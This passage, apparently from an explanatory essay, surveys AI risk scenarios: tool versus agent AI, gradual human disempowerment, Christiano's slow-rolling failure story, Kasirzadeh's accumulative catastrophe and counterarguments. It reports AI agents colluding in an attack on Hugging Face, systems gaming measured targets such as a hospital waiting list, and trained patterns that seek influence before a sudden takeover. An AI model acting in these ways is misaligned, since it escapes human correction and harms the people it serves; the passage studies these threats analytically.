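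Such a collection might not count as superintelligence in Bostrom's sense because, like the scientific community, it is not a single intellect. Its effects on work could still be the same as a superintelligence's. This route could also be fast, since Drexler expects automated research to accelerate. In his model, an intelligence explosion could still happen without a single powerful agent.

### Would tools stay tools?

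The charity analyst Holden Karnofsky distinguished tools, which work out the best action and display it, from agents, which also carry it out. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it suggests a route but leaves the driving to the user. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that people will not be satisfied with tools for long.

Gwern's first reason is that people slow machines down. If a human supervisor takes up half the time a share-trading system needs to make a decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed, while a competitor without a supervisor has no such limit. People can also make the results worse. In chess tournaments that allowed computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but later players mainly chose among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly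 lost because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as a wrong click.

His second reason is that agents can learn better than tools. An agent can choose which examples to study, how long to work on each problem and which experiment to try next. It can also do everything a tool does, since it can give an answer and take no other action.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that AI companies build agents because their users want them. It adds that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers intend. So far, Gwern has mostly been right about the market. By 2026 the leading companies were all selling agents, because many customers would rather have working code than advice on how to write it.

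Drexler includes agents with limited tasks among the services he envisions, but he argues that a general agent with broad goals offers no compelling advantage over a collection of services. Competition may force firms to automate fast, "tactical" decisions, but quality matters more than speed in strategic planning. An AI that could make excellent strategic decisions could also suggest excellent options, and he expects senior people to keep the final choice for themselves. If someone built a dangerous general agent anyway, others could use superhuman services to defend against it.

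Drexler has since clarified that he did not mean to dismiss the danger from agents. In a post quoted in the forum comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he says the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated".

Most agents in 2026 still behave like tools, which supports part of Drexler's argument. But he also argued that collusion among AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. Hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, which casts some doubt on this claim, though better barriers between the agents might have prevented them from cooperating. Drexler himself called for more study of how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

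Keeping the final choice may not give people much control either. Suppose an AI writes three plans for a chief executive, and she has learned that the one it recommends usually works best. She can still reject that plan, but if she almost never does, the AI is effectively running the company.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the whole of society could lose influence in much the same way. Their argument has six steps:

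1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people vote, shop and protest, and partly because they depend on people's work and thinking.
3. As AI replaces this work, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may be better than people at earning the rewards.
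5. Problems in one system spread to the others, since a company can use its wealth to influence laws, for example.
6. If all three systems drift away from what people want, people may lose the ability to command resources or affect decisions, and eventually even to survive.

The most important idea, in the second step, is that people gain influence from being needed as well as from voting. This influence is harder to notice than that of voting because no society has ever managed without people. In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Companies supply coffee to ordinary people because they can pay for it, and they can pay mainly because employers need their work.

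The same is true of governments, which need taxes. Suppose a country produces 100 units of income a year, 60 of them wages, and taxes all income at 30%. The government collects 30 units, 18 of them from wages. AI then raises output to 1,200 units while total wages stay at 60. The government now collects 360 units, and the share from wages has fallen from 60% to 5%. A general strike would once have ruined the government, because the machines stood idle without workers. If AI can run the machines, a strike costs the government only 5% of its revenue.

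Kulveit and colleagues also expect such a government to have less reason to invest in its people, but it would still have a financial reason to fund schools as long as education raised wages enough for the extra tax to cover its cost. If schools cost 2 units a year and raise total wages by 10, they bring in 3 units of tax and pay for themselves, both before and after automation. Workers can therefore lose their political leverage long before educating them stops being profitable for the government.

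Rentier states, whose governments live largely on income from oil or other resources, offer some precedent. These governments need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. Norway is an encouraging exception, since it was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so it does not show what would happen if a government stopped needing them altogether.

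Governments could make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would move the problem from the economy to the state. In the example, the government could give people 240 of its 360 units, making them several times richer than before. But they would get most of their income from a government that hardly depended on them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also models a gradual loss of control. In its model, AI displaces people from their jobs until they cannot afford to live, so a reliable payment from the state would prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues' account is more subtle because they think people could lose their influence even if they were comfortable. They call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet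 basic needs because AI companies can outbid them for land and energy.

Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them have tended to disappear with their followers, which limits how harmful a successful idea can be. This limit would weaken if AI could produce and spread ideas without people. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies will imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and developers now adjust their products to prevent such behaviour. The case is weak evidence that people are losing control of culture, but it shows how AI can help spread a pattern that nobody chose.

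### Slow damage and sudden collapse

Gradual change could also end abruptly. In *What failure looks like* (2019), published a year after he argued for a gradual takeoff, Christiano described how things might go wrong. He doubts that the disaster will come from a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. In the first part of his story, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". For example, an AI told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might make it harder for patients to join the list.

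A hospital that noticed this could change the target, as YouTube did when it stopped ranking videos by clicks. The first part of the story therefore needs a reason why people would not correct such mistakes. Christiano's second part suggests one. Training may favour patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, much as competition favours companies that grow. Such patterns could come to dominate a system and then cause a sudden breakdown. This outcome would be similar to a takeover, except that it would follow years of apparently successful use.

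In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. Both could end in human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

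Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals can break into household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust one another cannot cooperate on repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

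The chance of such a collapse depends mostly on how each failure affects the systems that are still working. Suppose a crisis tests five essential systems in turn, such as electricity, banking and hospitals, and each normally has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all five will fail in one crisis out of 100,000. If each failure doubles the chance of failure for all the remaining systems, all five will fail in about one crisis out of 160. But if people respond to each failure in a way that halves that chance, all five will fail in only about one crisis out of 100 million.

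Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows that a disruption can spread worldwide, but it is a poor example of an irreversible collapse, since most economies recovered within a few years.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, institutions stop working, whereas in gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, they keep working but no longer serve people. Breaking institutions takes much less capable AI than running them does, so Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't require AI that can do every job.

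### Could people change course?

The most natural reply to all these scenarios is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that makes them better. In their scenarios, he argues, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, which he finds implausible because people have often organised against new technology, from the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023. The local campaigns that stopped American data centres in early 2026 are further evidence for his view.

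Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly. Disempowerment is therefore less likely to be the "global and permanent" kind that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

But he does not expect a smooth outcome. People act on what they believe is coming, so a rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail. The expectation of superhuman AI could similarly cause a political upheaval before such AI exists, or even if it never does. He calls this a social singularity.

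The criticism of Kasirzadeh is a little too strong, since she allows for temporary recoveries and argues that society's ability to correct itself would gradually wear out. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would coordinate to stop the process. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and that countries that restricted AI might fall behind those that didn't. If so, differences between countries might not last. History gives some support to both sides. The machine-breakers of 1811 did not stop mechanised weaving, but later generations of workers won votes, unions and shorter hours, although they did so while employers and governments still needed them.

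Owners might also keep control when workers could not. A shareholder can vote to replace a company's managers even if AI does all the work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could live on income from capital, but cite Millidge's argument that ownership does not guarantee power when an economy changes quickly. England's landowners began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to industrialists. Ownership would also protect only some people's influence, since most households own few shares.

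A different reply is that machines have displaced workers for two centuries without making people powerless. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other tasks. AI might also be able to do the tasks that displaced workers would move to.

That answer is reasonable, but it depends on AI becoming able to do almost everything. By Jones and Tonetti's estimate, machines already do most of the tasks in American business but do not account for most of the income. People who do the remaining bottleneck tasks can cause serious disruption by going on strike. The economic part of gradual disempowerment therefore probably requires strong AI, and robots too, even if both arrive slowly. The one exception is if the only work left for people is pleasant but inessential, as in Restrepo's model. They could then keep their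 jobs and still lose their leverage.

The political part requires less automation. A government that wants to suppress its people needs soldiers, police and informers. They make up a small share of the workforce, and they sometimes refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon failed. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the number of people whose refusal mattered. A government could therefore escape this check while nearly everyone still had a job, although it would remain vulnerable to strikes.

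### Speed, capability or neither

Some of the effects that people blame on a sudden superintelligence would therefore also follow from one that developed gradually, and some do not need strong AI at all. The table groups the effects by what they mainly depend on.

| Effect | Depends mainly on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time to investigate a faulty system | Speed | The same fault is less dangerous if people have years to study it |
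| Workers who cannot retrain in time | Speed | Even a limited tool can cause this if it quickly eliminates a large occupation |
| One company far ahead of all others | Speed | A lead of a few months matters most when progress is accelerating |
| Labour's share of income falls close to zero | Capability | People keep a large share while they do any essential work |
| Governments no longer need workers or their taxes | Capability | AI and robots must be able to run nearly the whole economy |
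| A ruler needs fewer soldiers and police | Neither | AI has to replace people in only a few occupations |
| Software that pursues a bad target | Neither | Recommendation systems already do this |
| Attacks that spread through connected systems | Neither | A limited hacking tool can do great damage |
| Unrest caused by fear of AI | Neither | People react to what they expect |

These categories overlap. More capable AI would worsen every effect in the last four rows, and faster progress would leave less time to respond to any of them. Speed also affects whether people can prevent an outcome that depends on capability. A country that saw labour's share of income falling over thirty years could give its citizens shares in AI companies while their votes and strikes still had influence. After a takeoff lasting a few weeks, it would probably be too late for citizens to secure those shares.

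One disadvantage of slow progress is that a gradual loss of human influence could be mistaken for prosperity, whereas a sudden crisis would be obvious. Kulveit and colleagues therefore recommend measuring this loss by tracking AI's share of national income separately from labour's and capital's, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much of what people read is written by AI. Kasirzadeh similarly wants a network of regulators to watch for small harms that add up across different parts of society, alongside central control of the most advanced AI.

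The problem would be easier to measure than to fix. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring that humans make critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and developing AI delegates that could represent individuals' interests. But they expect companies and countries to resist any rule that would burden them heavily, and they say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.
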